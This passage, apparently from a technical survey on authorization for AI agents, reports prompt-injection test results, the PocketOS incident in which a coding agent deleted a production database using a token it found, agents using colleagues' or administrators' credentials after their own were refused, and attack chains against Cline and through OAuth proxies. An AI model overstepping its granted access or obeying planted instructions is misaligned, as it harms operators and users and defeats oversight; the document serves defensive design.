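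The tests covered ten models in April and May 2026 and ran each scenario once. At first, as in OpenClaw and similar agents, the models were not told who wrote a document or given a list of permissions. They passed 5.8% of pairs and carried out both actions in 55%. The pass rate reveals little about the models' judgement, because without that information the two halves of a pair are identical and a model can pass only by random variation. The 55% figure shows that models usually act when they have no information about authority.

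With a label on each tool result and a list of permissions, the models passed 49% of pairs. They completed the permitted action in 63% of pairs, so in about 14% they carried out both the permitted action and the forbidden one, down from 55%. In the other 37%, they did not complete the permitted action. When a model gave a reason, it was most often that the material was sensitive, such as HR data. When the only question was who had written the document, six of the ten models did worse with both the labels and the permission list than with the labels alone. The percentages pool all three kinds of pair, only one of which involves users who exceed their own permissions.

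Carefully written attacks succeed more often. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models, combining each of 100 harmless requests with five injected instructions, for 500 attacks per model and agent design. The attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average against agents that alternate between reasoning and acting, and 79.05% against agents that first write a plan. The most successful attacks usually tampered with the workspace, for instance by mislabelling unfinished tasks. Models more often recognised attempts to destroy data or disrupt infrastructure.

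Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, summarises tests of 27 models in which the injected text presented a dangerous action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, which companies might choose for high volumes of work, attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for fifteen flagship models. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. The test environment blocked the actions, so these are rates of attempts, not breaches. The wording of the attack also had a large effect. Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials when the injected text was crude and in 45.9% when it appeared to belong to the task. A developer who tests only with crude text could therefore conclude that a vulnerable model is safe.

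The results cannot be combined into a single success rate because the attacks, models and definitions of success differ. They also do not measure how often attackers target agents in ordinary use.

### Training the model or checking its actions

One response is to train models to recognise and refuse such requests. Surapani and colleagues accept that this reduces the number of unauthorised actions models propose, but reject it as the only protection. A trained model complies with some probability, nobody can verify its behaviour against every possible input, and its refusals leave no record of a policy decision.

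The probability matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a model fails 1% of the time, 300 attempts give the attacker about a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, but an attacker who varies the wording may do better than this.

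The alternative is a check outside the model. Mellafe Zuvic examined three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three can restrict which tools or actions a model can use, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are permissible. A model with access to a payout tool can therefore supply any account number. Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain executed it. A separate program called ScopeGate refused the same call because the account was not on a list the operator had written. None of 48 prepared attempts to get around ScopeGate succeeded. Over 40 rounds, an attacking model that could read the reasons for each refusal made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate denied them all.

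The list has to come from a source that the model cannot influence, or text that changes the call could change the list as well. It also has to be narrow enough, because if the operator of ticket 17's agent listed all 40 services as valid targets, a program like ScopeGate would approve replacing the payroll key. The check can also contain mistakes. An early version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that the comparison with the spending limit failed to reject. In the Instagram case, the check that failed was also outside the model. Such bugs are serious, but a programmer can find one, fix it and test the fix, which nobody can do with a model's general willingness to comply.

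Surapani and colleagues identify a trade-off in where to put the check. A check close to the model has more information about the task, but calls can bypass it by another route. A check close to the resource is harder to bypass but often has only the credential holder's identity. Planted instructions make the choice difficult because detecting them requires information about which text caused the call. Siu, Shi and colleagues point out that no access list contains that information, so a system would have to track where each piece of content came from.

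They also calculated that a perfect outside check, one that blocked every unauthorised call, would raise the share of pairs passed only from 49% to 63%, because a check cannot make a model carry out a permitted action it never attempted. Only better models can fix that failure. The case for an outside check is much stronger for unauthorised actions, and refusal rates alone are a poor measure of safety. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations should also examine which unauthorised effects remain possible. A model that refused every planted instruction in a test would have a perfect refusal rate, even though the token it uses for ticket 17 could still change the keys of 39 other services.

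## How a credential issued for one step is used for another

Even without an attack or improper request, an agent can use ticket 17's token outside the step that required it, as it did with the shipping key. This can happen because the token permits more than the step needs, or because the agent uses a correctly scoped token to perform the same operation for a different task.

### Excess scope and a change of task

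A token has excess scope if it permits more than its purpose requires. Suppose at 10:03, while still working on ticket 17, the agent notices that the payroll key is two years old and replaces it too. The engineer on duty approved replacing only a billing key, but the key service makes the change because the token permits it.

An agent can reuse a token for the wrong task even when the token's scope is as narrow as the company can make it. Suppose the company had limited the token to the billing key. The agent closes ticket 17 at 10:04 and starts on ticket 18, a complaint about late invoices. At 10:25 it concludes that a new billing key might help and uses the token from ticket 17 to create one. Nobody approved a second replacement, and billing may stop working until someone loads the newest key.

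| | Payroll key at 10:03 | Billing key at 10:25 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the token | Replace keys, on any service | Replace keys, on billing only |
| Task in progress | Ticket 17 | Ticket 18 |
| Signature check | Passes | Passes |
| Expiry check (11:00) | Passes | Passes |
| Scope check | Passes | Passes |
| Would a billing-only scope stop it? | Yes | No |

The last row differs because the key service does not check which task a request belongs to. Each request can be written as (*o*, *r*, *t*), where *o* is the operation, *r* the resource and *t* the task. The engineer approved (replace, billing key, ticket 17). The token contains a set *S* of permitted pairs, and the key service tests only whether (*o*, *r*) ∈ *S*. Removing the pairs for the other 39 services from *S* stops the payroll change. But no choice of *S* can allow the billing change for ticket 17 and refuse the one for ticket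 18, because both have the same *o* and *r*. To refuse the later change, the company would have to make the token expire sooner or tie it to one exact action.

### What makes reuse possible

The key service cannot enforce the purpose of ticket 17's token because it receives neither the ticket nor the engineer's approval. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) lists six recurring weaknesses of coding agents, including credentials that are broader or longer-lived than the task requires. A software update rarely fixes these weaknesses, since every component may be working as designed. The organisation has to change what the agent can do or how its requests reach other systems.

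*Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, describes agents that worked through people's own accounts. The credentials that let them approve a colleague's code change also let them suspend the rule requiring that approval. Agent sessions made every change to the rule found in the transcripts, although the transcripts would not show changes that a person made through the website. According to the study, the weakness existed before the agents, but they exercised it far more often.

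A leftover credential can be used until it expires. After ticket 17 closes, its token works for another 56 minutes. Many agents hold credentials that last much longer. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 53% rely on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth.

The agent must also be able to reach the credential later. A vault hides the secrets stored in it, but a coding agent that can run shell commands can search the rest of the machine, where people leave keys in configuration files and old scripts. *Agent Authenticator* also cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the same protocol, of which 2,117 were valid. A secret printed by a command can also stay in the conversation, where the model can find it later.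 *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) adds that files and processes can outlast a task and create risks for later ones.

Finally, programs pass credentials on without anyone deciding that they should. Developers often store credentials in environment variables, which are named values that a program normally passes to every program it starts. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), each tool process, sub-agent and tool server therefore inherits the agent's credentials. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) explains that the agent's software removes nothing from the environment before starting these programs. A sub-agent that only has to summarise ticket 17 could receive the power to replace keys, unless the company sets rules for what sub-agents inherit.

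### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

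The agent looked for a token that would let it delete the Railway volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single deletion request, and Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database and the backups that PocketOS could see.

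Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account and confirms the main facts. Railway's API authenticated the request and carried it out, as it would have for a person's command or an automated deployment.

The two accounts disagree about whether customers can limit what a Railway token can do. Crane writes that every token is "effectively root", able to do anything, and that customers cannot limit tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and that customers can restrict a project token to one environment. Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

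Railway had narrower tokens, but they might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab doesn't describe any limit on which operations an account, workspace or project token can perform. If the domains belonged to the same project and environment as the database, a token that could manage the domains could presumably also have deleted the volume.

A person could make the same mistake with Railway's API. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, a customer reports deleting the wrong volume on 13 April and losing production data. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. The PocketOS case was new in that the agent searched for a token and chose deletion on its own.

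When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question, though Crane treats it as a confession. The deletion is much better evidence for Crane's wider point that safety rules in a model's instructions do not enforce anything.

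The next morning, customers arrived at rental companies that could not see their reservations. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data.

The data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April, and Abdelwahab states that the customer has everything back. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, but the API call had also deleted the backup records, which made the backups appear unavailable. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares the case with two other deletions by agents. In all three, the agent's instructions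 failed to stop it, and the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach.

Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to deletions made through its API and to backups, and promised to make each token's scope clearer. It also directs customers to its server for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a tool it has permission to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

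The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane places it one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April and refers to the morning after the deletion as Saturday. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as Friday 25 April, but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday.

### Theft and use from outside

The PocketOS token never left the company's control, but an outsider who steals a credential can exploit excess scope in the same way, as happened to Cline, an open-source coding agent.

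In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports that people file on GitHub. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could file a report and that the agent could run shell commands while reading it. This allowed an attack in several steps:

1. An attacker puts instructions in the title of a report, and the agent runs the attacker's code.
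2. The code fills a shared cache with junk until GitHub removes the legitimate files, and then plants altered files in their place.
3. The program that publishes Cline's nightly test versions loads the altered files.
4. The attacker's code, now running inside the publishing program, copies its tokens.

Adnan Khan, who found the flaw, writes in *Clinejection* (2026) that these tokens could also publish official releases. Two marketplaces for editor extensions tie a token to the publisher, so a token for the test extension also works for the official one. The npm registry, which distributes JavaScript software, ties a token to a package, and Cline used one package for both its test and official command-line releases. The tokens therefore gave more access than test releases needed, even before they were stolen.

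Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February after getting no response. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. After a management page showed no active tokens, the company told Khan on 11 February that all the old ones had stopped working. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool with an added script that installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent system, on users' computers. Cline replaced the release about eight hours later and found no malicious code in it.

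Nobody has established exactly how the token leaked. Khan found signs of a poisoned cache in nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February, but describes the agent that sorted the reports only as the most obvious entry point.

The theft of tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, affected many more organisations. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, which store records about their clients, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. According to the security firm Mandiant's investigation, as summarised in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

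Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

The intruder then searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud keys, which could be used in further thefts. Larsen and colleagues consider finding these credentials the main aim of the campaign. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, found 104 of its API tokens in its own stolen data. It replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use. Drift was an AI product, but the intruder took tokens from where the company stored them, and the published accounts do not describe a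 model choosing to misuse anything.

Credential theft leaves traces that an agent's reuse of its own credential does not. Salesloft published the IP addresses Drift connected from and told its partners to treat authenticated connections from any other address as suspect. That check would have missed the PocketOS deletion if the agent sent its request from the computer where it normally worked. Tying the token to a cryptographic key held by the agent's program would stop an outsider from using it, but the program could use that key for ticket 18 as easily as for ticket 17.

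### How often agents use credentials that nobody gave them

Developers have seen this behaviour in their own models. Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about two months before an agent running that model deleted PocketOS's data. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic describing "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal pilot use. The American Bazaar reports that the model used a GitHub token that was not its own in one case, and in another used a Slack token from its environment to interact with systems it was not supposed to access.

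OpenAI describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents had permission to attack a simulated network, but GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. The institute says one possible contributing cause is that it had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. These reports show that capable models do this, but not how often.

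Lim and Neo (2026) measured one such case in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut 100 real coding sessions off partway through and had a second model play the user from there. The user asked the agent to upload its code and open a pull request, which proposes the code for inclusion in a project. The simulated system rejected the agent's own credential, but a nearby file contained a colleague's valid one. Nobody mentioned that file or suggested using it.

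The three models tested used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often. With numbers this small, the ranking could be due to chance. In one session, DeepSeek's reasoning included "switching accounts might be risky. Let me just try switching accounts." It then opened the pull request under the colleague's name. When the simulated user objected and asked whether the agent could close the pull request, the agent closed it using the colleague's account again.

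These rates probably understate how often the models use a credential once they have found it. Lim and Neo report that in some sessions the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the file. They do not say in how many sessions it did, so readers cannot calculate the rate for those sessions alone.

Kaya and colleagues measured how often agents use a credential they find in a database. They ran small models with published weights on accounts with narrow permissions and planted an administrator's credential in one of the tables. The agents saw the credential in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24, which is 0.6% of all trials but 23% of those in which an agent saw it. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the credential. The agents usually used it after the database had refused a request, mostly to change the database's structure in ways their own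 account did not allow.

The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance. The one task they had designed to test for the behaviour produced no cases, because the agents did not find the credential in any of its 288 trials. In 127 of those trials, the agents guessed administrator accounts instead, and the databases rejected every attempt. The models were also much smaller than those companies use for demanding work, so the 23% is not a reliable estimate for current flagship models.

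In both experiments, and at PocketOS, the agent used another credential after its own failed or did not match. The usual advice to give agents less authority still holds, but a refusal can prompt an agent to look for other access, so a narrow credential protects little if the agent can also access a broad one.

### Short lifetimes and narrow scopes

A shorter lifetime is the simplest defence against an agent using one task's token for another. If ticket 17's token lasted five minutes instead of 60, it would expire at 10:05, and the agent could not use it for ticket 18 at 10:25. Short lifetimes also reduce the risk from old credentials left in files. Abdelwahab describes the PocketOS token as long-lived, and a token that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. The person who published the Cline package used a token at least eight days after Cline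 had removed the vulnerable workflows.

A short-lived token can still be misused before it expires, as with the payroll key at 10:03. Cline has since stopped using stored npm tokens, and its publishing program now proves its identity to npm for each release. An attacker can no longer steal a token for later use, but one who controlled the publishing program could still release a package while it ran. Cline also stopped that program from loading files from the shared cache, which closes the route that Khan described.

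Short-lived access tokens are awkward for long tasks. A three-hour job needs three tokens that last an hour each, or 36 that last five minutes. If a person had to approve every renewal, the agent would spend much of its time waiting. Companies therefore often give the agent a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for new access tokens. The refresh token then becomes the main credential to protect. Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both kinds after the Drift theft, because the intruder could otherwise have kept obtaining new access tokens.

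Narrowing a credential's scope removes excess permissions, but experiments by Kaya and colleagues show how much damage the remaining permissions can allow. Their restricted accounts followed the database vendors' advice where it existed, and generally could not delete whole tables but could still delete rows. The restrictions ended the loss of original data on Valkey and Kafka, but the loss stayed almost the same on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse. Between a third and slightly over half of that remaining loss came from agents following a deletion instruction planted in the data, which the restricted accounts allowed them to do. The narrower permissions mainly protected a backup copy that agents would otherwise have deleted.

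A scope that is too narrow can also stop legitimate work. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* describes enforcing a separate policy for each task as a promising alternative, but researchers have tested this on relatively few coding workflows.

The usual alternative is for the agent to ask a person whenever it needs more authority. If a breach exposed all 40 of the company's keys, an agent with single-key tokens would send the engineer on duty 40 requests, and the engineer might well approve the last 30 without reading them. *Who Approved This?* describes a startup where agent sessions submitted every approval that the author's account gave to colleagues' changes while the approval rule was in force. Most of these approvals went through a script that checked the automated tests and then approved. Of the changes that entered the main code, 71 had no other approval,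 and the records did not show whether the author or the session had decided to approve them.

Customers also cannot get a token with a narrower scope than the service offers. Crane could not have limited an ordinary Railway token to domains, and Cline could not have obtained a marketplace token that worked only for test versions of its extension. Khan suggests publishing test versions under a separate name and a separate publisher account, whose tokens cannot be used to publish official releases. This works, but the company has to maintain another identity for each restriction the service doesn't offer.

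Railway's 48-hour delay avoids several of these problems because it makes the effect of an action reversible without changing the credential. It protects against an agent, a thief or a tired employee, and nobody has to predict what a task will need. But it only works for actions that can wait. A delay would not have stopped the Drift intruder from reading data, and it would defeat the purpose of ticket 17, where the leaked billing key has to stop working immediately.

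## Passing authority down a chain of agents without enlarging it

Suppose the operations agent working on ticket 17 now hands step 4 to a second agent, the key agent, which specialises in replacing keys. The key agent reaches the key service through a tool server, a program that offers the service's functions to agents as tools. Authority to replace the billing key then passes from the engineer on duty through the operations agent, the key agent and the tool server before the key service makes the change, a sequence called a delegation chain.

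The easiest approach is for each participant to forward the ticket 17 token to the next. The key service then receives a token that names the engineer and the operations agent, but doesn't show that the key agent chose this request or whether the operations agent asked for one new key or forty. Alternatively, the authorization server can issue the key agent a new token in the agent's own name. This token identifies the agent but not the person it is acting for, so the key service can't check whether that person may replace the key. Anyone who can persuade the key agent to act benefits from its permissions, as Hardy's customer did from the compiler's.

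Common agent toolkits do little to discourage either shortcut. *Delegation Without Trust* examined three of them, running a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three narrows authority when one agent passes work to another, or records on whose behalf an agent acts. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose, but the finding is still easy to believe because none of the toolkits is presented as an authorization system. Mellafe Zuvic also found that LangGraph does not check the values in tool calls by default.

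### The Model Context Protocol's rule against forwarding tokens

The Model Context Protocol forbids a server from passing on a token it receives. *Authorization Security Considerations* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires the server to reject any token that does not name it as the intended recipient. If the server calls another service, it needs a separate token from that service's authorization server. Clients must also state which server a token is for when they request it. The relevant revision of the protocol went live on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

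In the ticket 17 chain, the tool server would have to refuse the forwarded token because the token's audience field names the key service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids this kind of forwarding, which it calls token passthrough, for several reasons. Forwarding can bypass controls that depend on a token's audience, such as a limit on a client's requests. The last service's logs may show the wrong program as the source of a request. A thief with a stolen token can use the server as a proxy to extract data. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can also access the others.

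The ban does not determine what the separate token should contain. A tool server could obtain one in its own name with permission to replace any key, and the key service would again be unable to identify the original requester. *Delegation Without Trust* finds that the protocol's authorization rules do not provide for narrowing authority at each hop or recording delegation between agents. Many servers also don't follow the existing rules. The paper cites a measurement of 7,973 live remote servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without any authentication. The researchers tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

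### Proxies that act as confused deputies

The protocol has a further rule for proxy servers, which connect many client programs to an outside service. Such a proxy may identify itself to the outside service with one fixed client ID, so that service cannot distinguish between the clients behind it. An attack is possible if the proxy also lets new clients register themselves, the outside authorization server remembers a user's consent in a browser cookie, and the proxy does not ask the user to approve each client. It proceeds as follows:

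1. A user connects through the proxy and approves it, and the outside authorization server stores a consent cookie in the user's browser.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts an authorization request for the new client.
4. When the user clicks the link, the outside server finds the cookie for the proxy's ID and skips the consent screen.
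5. The proxy's authorization code, a short-lived value that a client exchanges for a token, goes to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token to the proxy and reaches the outside service as the user.

The user approved the proxy while using one client, and the proxy applied that approval to another. The proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and ask the user before forwarding a request from a new one. Its consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the return address. As with Example Corp's external ID, the deputy must keep track of whom it is serving. A newer version of Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that the July revision deprecated this kind of self-registration, although the attack still works on proxies that support it.

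### Token exchange

Token exchange, an OAuth standard (RFC 8693), lets a service obtain a separate token without losing the user's identity. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a request in which a program presents a token and asks the authorization server for another to use elsewhere. The request includes a subject token, which represents the person for whom the program is acting, and can include an actor token, which represents the program that will act.

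The new token can express either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, it identifies only the user, and the receiving service cannot distinguish the agent from that user. With delegation, it names both. After the key agent takes over step 4, a delegation token for ticket 17 might contain these fields, with the expiry written as a clock time for readability:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-authorization-server",
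  "aud": "key-service",
  "sub": "duty-engineer",
  "act": {
    "sub": "key-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "operations-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "keys.replace",
  "exp": "10:05"
}
```

The `sub` field names the engineer who granted the authority. The outer `act` field names the key agent, which is using that authority now, and the inner `act` field names the operations agent, which held it before. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft from April 2026, separates both roles from `client_id`, which identifies a program's registration with the authorization server. With these fields, the key service can check the permissions of both the engineer and the key agent, which neither shortcut allowed.

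The record of earlier agents is less dependable. Under the standard, earlier actors are informational only, so the key service should not base its decision on the operations agent's entry. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that no common rules exist for preserving, extending or validating the chain of actors over several exchanges, so one authorization server might keep the operations agent in the chain while another drops it. Their draft proposes six formats that differ in how much of the chain a service can see and whether it can verify the chain cryptographically.

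An exchange also leaves the original token unchanged, so the operations agent still has a token that covers 40 services unless the company has made it single-use. Jones and colleagues do not require that revoking the old token also revoke the new one. If the engineer withdrew the approval at 10:02, the key agent's token could therefore keep working until 10:05 unless the company had built a way to revoke both.

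Careless requests can also make the new token too broad. A client that asks for several permissions at several services is asking for every permission at every service. If an agent needs to read settings at the billing service and replace a key at the key service, requesting both permissions at both services gives it four combinations of permission and service when it needs two.

### Transaction tokens

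Transaction tokens are a newer way to keep information about a request together as it moves between services. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) describes them as short-lived signed tokens containing fixed information about the user, certain parameters of the call and its context. The first service to receive a request sends the access token to a transaction token service, which validates it and issues a transaction token. Later services use the transaction token to decide whether to allow each call. For ticket 17, the token could record that the job concerns the billing key, and neither agent could change this record without invalidating the signature.

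The base specification is an IETF draft, and Raut's proposal extends it to agents. The `sub` field names the engineer, and the `act` field names the agent that obtained the original access token. Both stay fixed throughout the transaction. Another field, `agentic_ctx`, records the originating agent, the current agent and the number of hops. When the operations agent hands work to the key agent, the transaction token service replaces the token and updates `agentic_ctx`.

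In Raut's design, `act` names the operations agent even while the key agent is acting, whereas the outer `act` field in the exchanged token above names the key agent. A key service that confused the two formats would check the wrong agent's permissions. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* proposes a common structure for the field across several token types, including transaction tokens, because current systems represent actors inconsistently.

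A transaction token service covers one trust domain, a group of systems under a common security policy. A chain that continues into another company therefore needs an additional arrangement between the two companies. Raut's draft is an individual proposal, not a standard, and its May 2026 version expires on 23 November 2026.

### Narrowing a credential with macaroons

A complete record of a delegation chain does not limit what anyone in it can do. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) notes that token exchange can record the chain but does not reduce authority at each hop. The exchanged token for ticket 17 names everyone correctly, but its scope, `keys.replace`, still covers all 40 services. If the key agent replaced the payroll key, payroll would stop, and the logs would only help an investigator afterwards.

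The missing property is attenuation, which means that an agent can pass on all or part of its authority but never more. Let *C*ᵢ be the set of operations and resources permitted at hop *i*. Attenuation requires *C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ at every hop, so the last participant's authority is a subset of the first one's. If an agent drops a permission before passing the work on, no later agent can recover it from the credential it receives.

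Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, enforce this rule with cryptography. A macaroon is a credential to which any holder can add conditions, called caveats, but no holder can remove them. It uses HMAC, a function that combines a key with a message to produce a short tag. Someone who has the tag but not the key cannot work out the key or compute the correct tag for a different message.

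Suppose the key service has a secret *K* and issues the operations agent a macaroon with the identifier "ticket-17". The service's records state that this identifier permits replacing any of the 40 services' keys until 11:00. The service computes the initial tag as *t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "ticket-17"). Each participant then adds a caveat and uses the current tag as the key for the next one:

- *t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "service = billing")
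- *t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "time < 10:05")
- *t*₃ = HMAC(*t*₂, "time < 10:03")

It passes on the identifier, the list of caveats and the newest tag, but not the earlier tags.

| Hop | New caveat | Authority passed on | Service-minutes from 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first hop | None | Any of 40 services until 11:00 | 2,400 |
| 1. Operations agent to key agent | Billing only | Billing until 11:00 | 60 |
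| 2. Key agent to tool server | Before 10:05 | Billing until 10:05 | 5 |
| 3. Tool server to key service | Before 10:03 | Billing until 10:03 | 3 |

When the request arrives, the key service recomputes the tags from *K* and compares the result with *t*₃. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat. The key agent cannot remove the limit to billing, because it would need *t*₀ and has only *t*₁. Adding "service = payroll" would not help either, since a request must satisfy all the caveats and no service is both billing and payroll. The last caveat reduces the harm if someone copies the macaroon from the key service's logs after 10:03.

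An agent can narrow a macaroon without contacting an authorization server, whereas each token exchange requires contact with one. But narrowing is optional, because the rule *C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ allows the two sets to be equal. An operations agent that forgets the first caveat, or follows a planted instruction to omit it, can therefore pass on its full authority. Even when it adds the caveats, it keeps *t*₀ after the handoff, so they limit only the agents further down the chain.

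### Why holding a valid token is not enough

A macaroon limited to billing still works for anyone who holds it, and for any purpose its caveats do not exclude. Gallo uses macaroons as one example of a more general gap, which is that holding a token proves control of the token but not that its use continues the request that caused it. If the key agent still holds the billing macaroon when it takes on ticket 18, the complaint about late invoices, it can use the macaroon for that ticket too.

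The gap matters most when an agent has more than one source of authority. Suppose the key agent has the billing macaroon for ticket 17 and a standing credential that lets it replace any key during nightly maintenance. Someone then comments on the ticket, asking for a new payroll key. A system that authorizes by possession checks whether the agent holds any credential that covers (replace, payroll key). The maintenance credential does, so the system allows the change.

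Gallo proves that no system can have all three of the following properties:

- Its authorization decisions ignore the chain of causes behind an action.
- Its agents can hold authority of their own in addition to what a requester gives them.
- No request can cause an agent to use a privilege that the request's origin lacked.

Giving up the last property would allow confused deputies, and giving up agents' own authority is impractical because the key agent needs its maintenance permission. Gallo therefore gives up the first property and makes each decision depend on the action's lineage, the sequence of steps that led to it.

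In this model, a lineage starts when a person or program expresses an intent within its privileges. The privileges it selects form the origin context, *C*₀. A step *s*ᵢ₊₁ validly follows *s*ᵢ if

PoR(*s*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) and *C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ.

PoR, or "proof of relationship", is evidence that the later step continues the earlier one. The subset condition is ordinary attenuation. If every step is valid, the final service permits an action only if it is in *C*ₙ, the context at the last step, and therefore also in *C*₀. The engineer's approval gives ticket 17 an origin context of {(replace, billing key)}. The request in the comment for a payroll key fails because that privilege is not in the set, whatever other credentials the key agent has.

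The model also prevents the reuse for ticket 18, which no choice of scope could do, because the complaint about invoices starts a different lineage whose origin context does not include replacing a key. A second replacement of the billing key within ticket 17 would still satisfy the condition, because a set of privileges does not record how often they have been used. Limiting the number of uses requires an additional mechanism, such as a nonce.

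Capabilities already provide this guarantee over one hop. Gallo treats using a capability in the request that carries it as a single proof of relationship, so a capability system that preserved the relationship at every hop would meet the model's conditions.

The proof that authority never grows is short because it follows almost directly from the subset condition. Producing evidence of the relationship between steps is harder, and Gallo leaves this to a separate enforcement system. Trusted hardware or verifiable credentials might supply that evidence. The model also assumes a single line of steps, so it would need an extension if the operations agent assigned work to two agents at once and combined their results. Gallo does not settle whether revoking an approval should stop only future steps or cancel the whole lineage. Services that use different names for permissions also need rules to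 translate between them, and an overly permissive translation would grant extra authority.

A more serious gap is that the model does not determine when an agent may start a new lineage of its own. The key agent may legitimately do so for nightly maintenance. If the comment on ticket 17 leads it to classify the payroll change as maintenance, the change starts from the agent's own privileges, and every later step satisfies the subset condition. Gallo acknowledges this and leaves it to the enforcement system. For AI agents, this is close to the original problem, because a manipulated language model must not be the component that classifies its own reason for acting.

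### An experiment with four parties

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) built and attacked a delegation chain in a synthetic healthcare workflow. They used Agent2Agent, a protocol through which separately built agents exchange messages and coordinate tasks. A reimbursement client asks a patient agent to claim the cost of a treatment. The patient agent contacts a hospital agent, which sends the validated claim to an insurance agent.

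The researchers added three layers of protection to the ordinary workflow. The first is a signed description of the current caller. The second is evidence of the original authorization, including the maximum amount, the beneficiary and the path from agent to agent. An HMAC protects this evidence, and the components that create or check it share one secret key. The third is a signature on each request, which the sender makes with its own private key.

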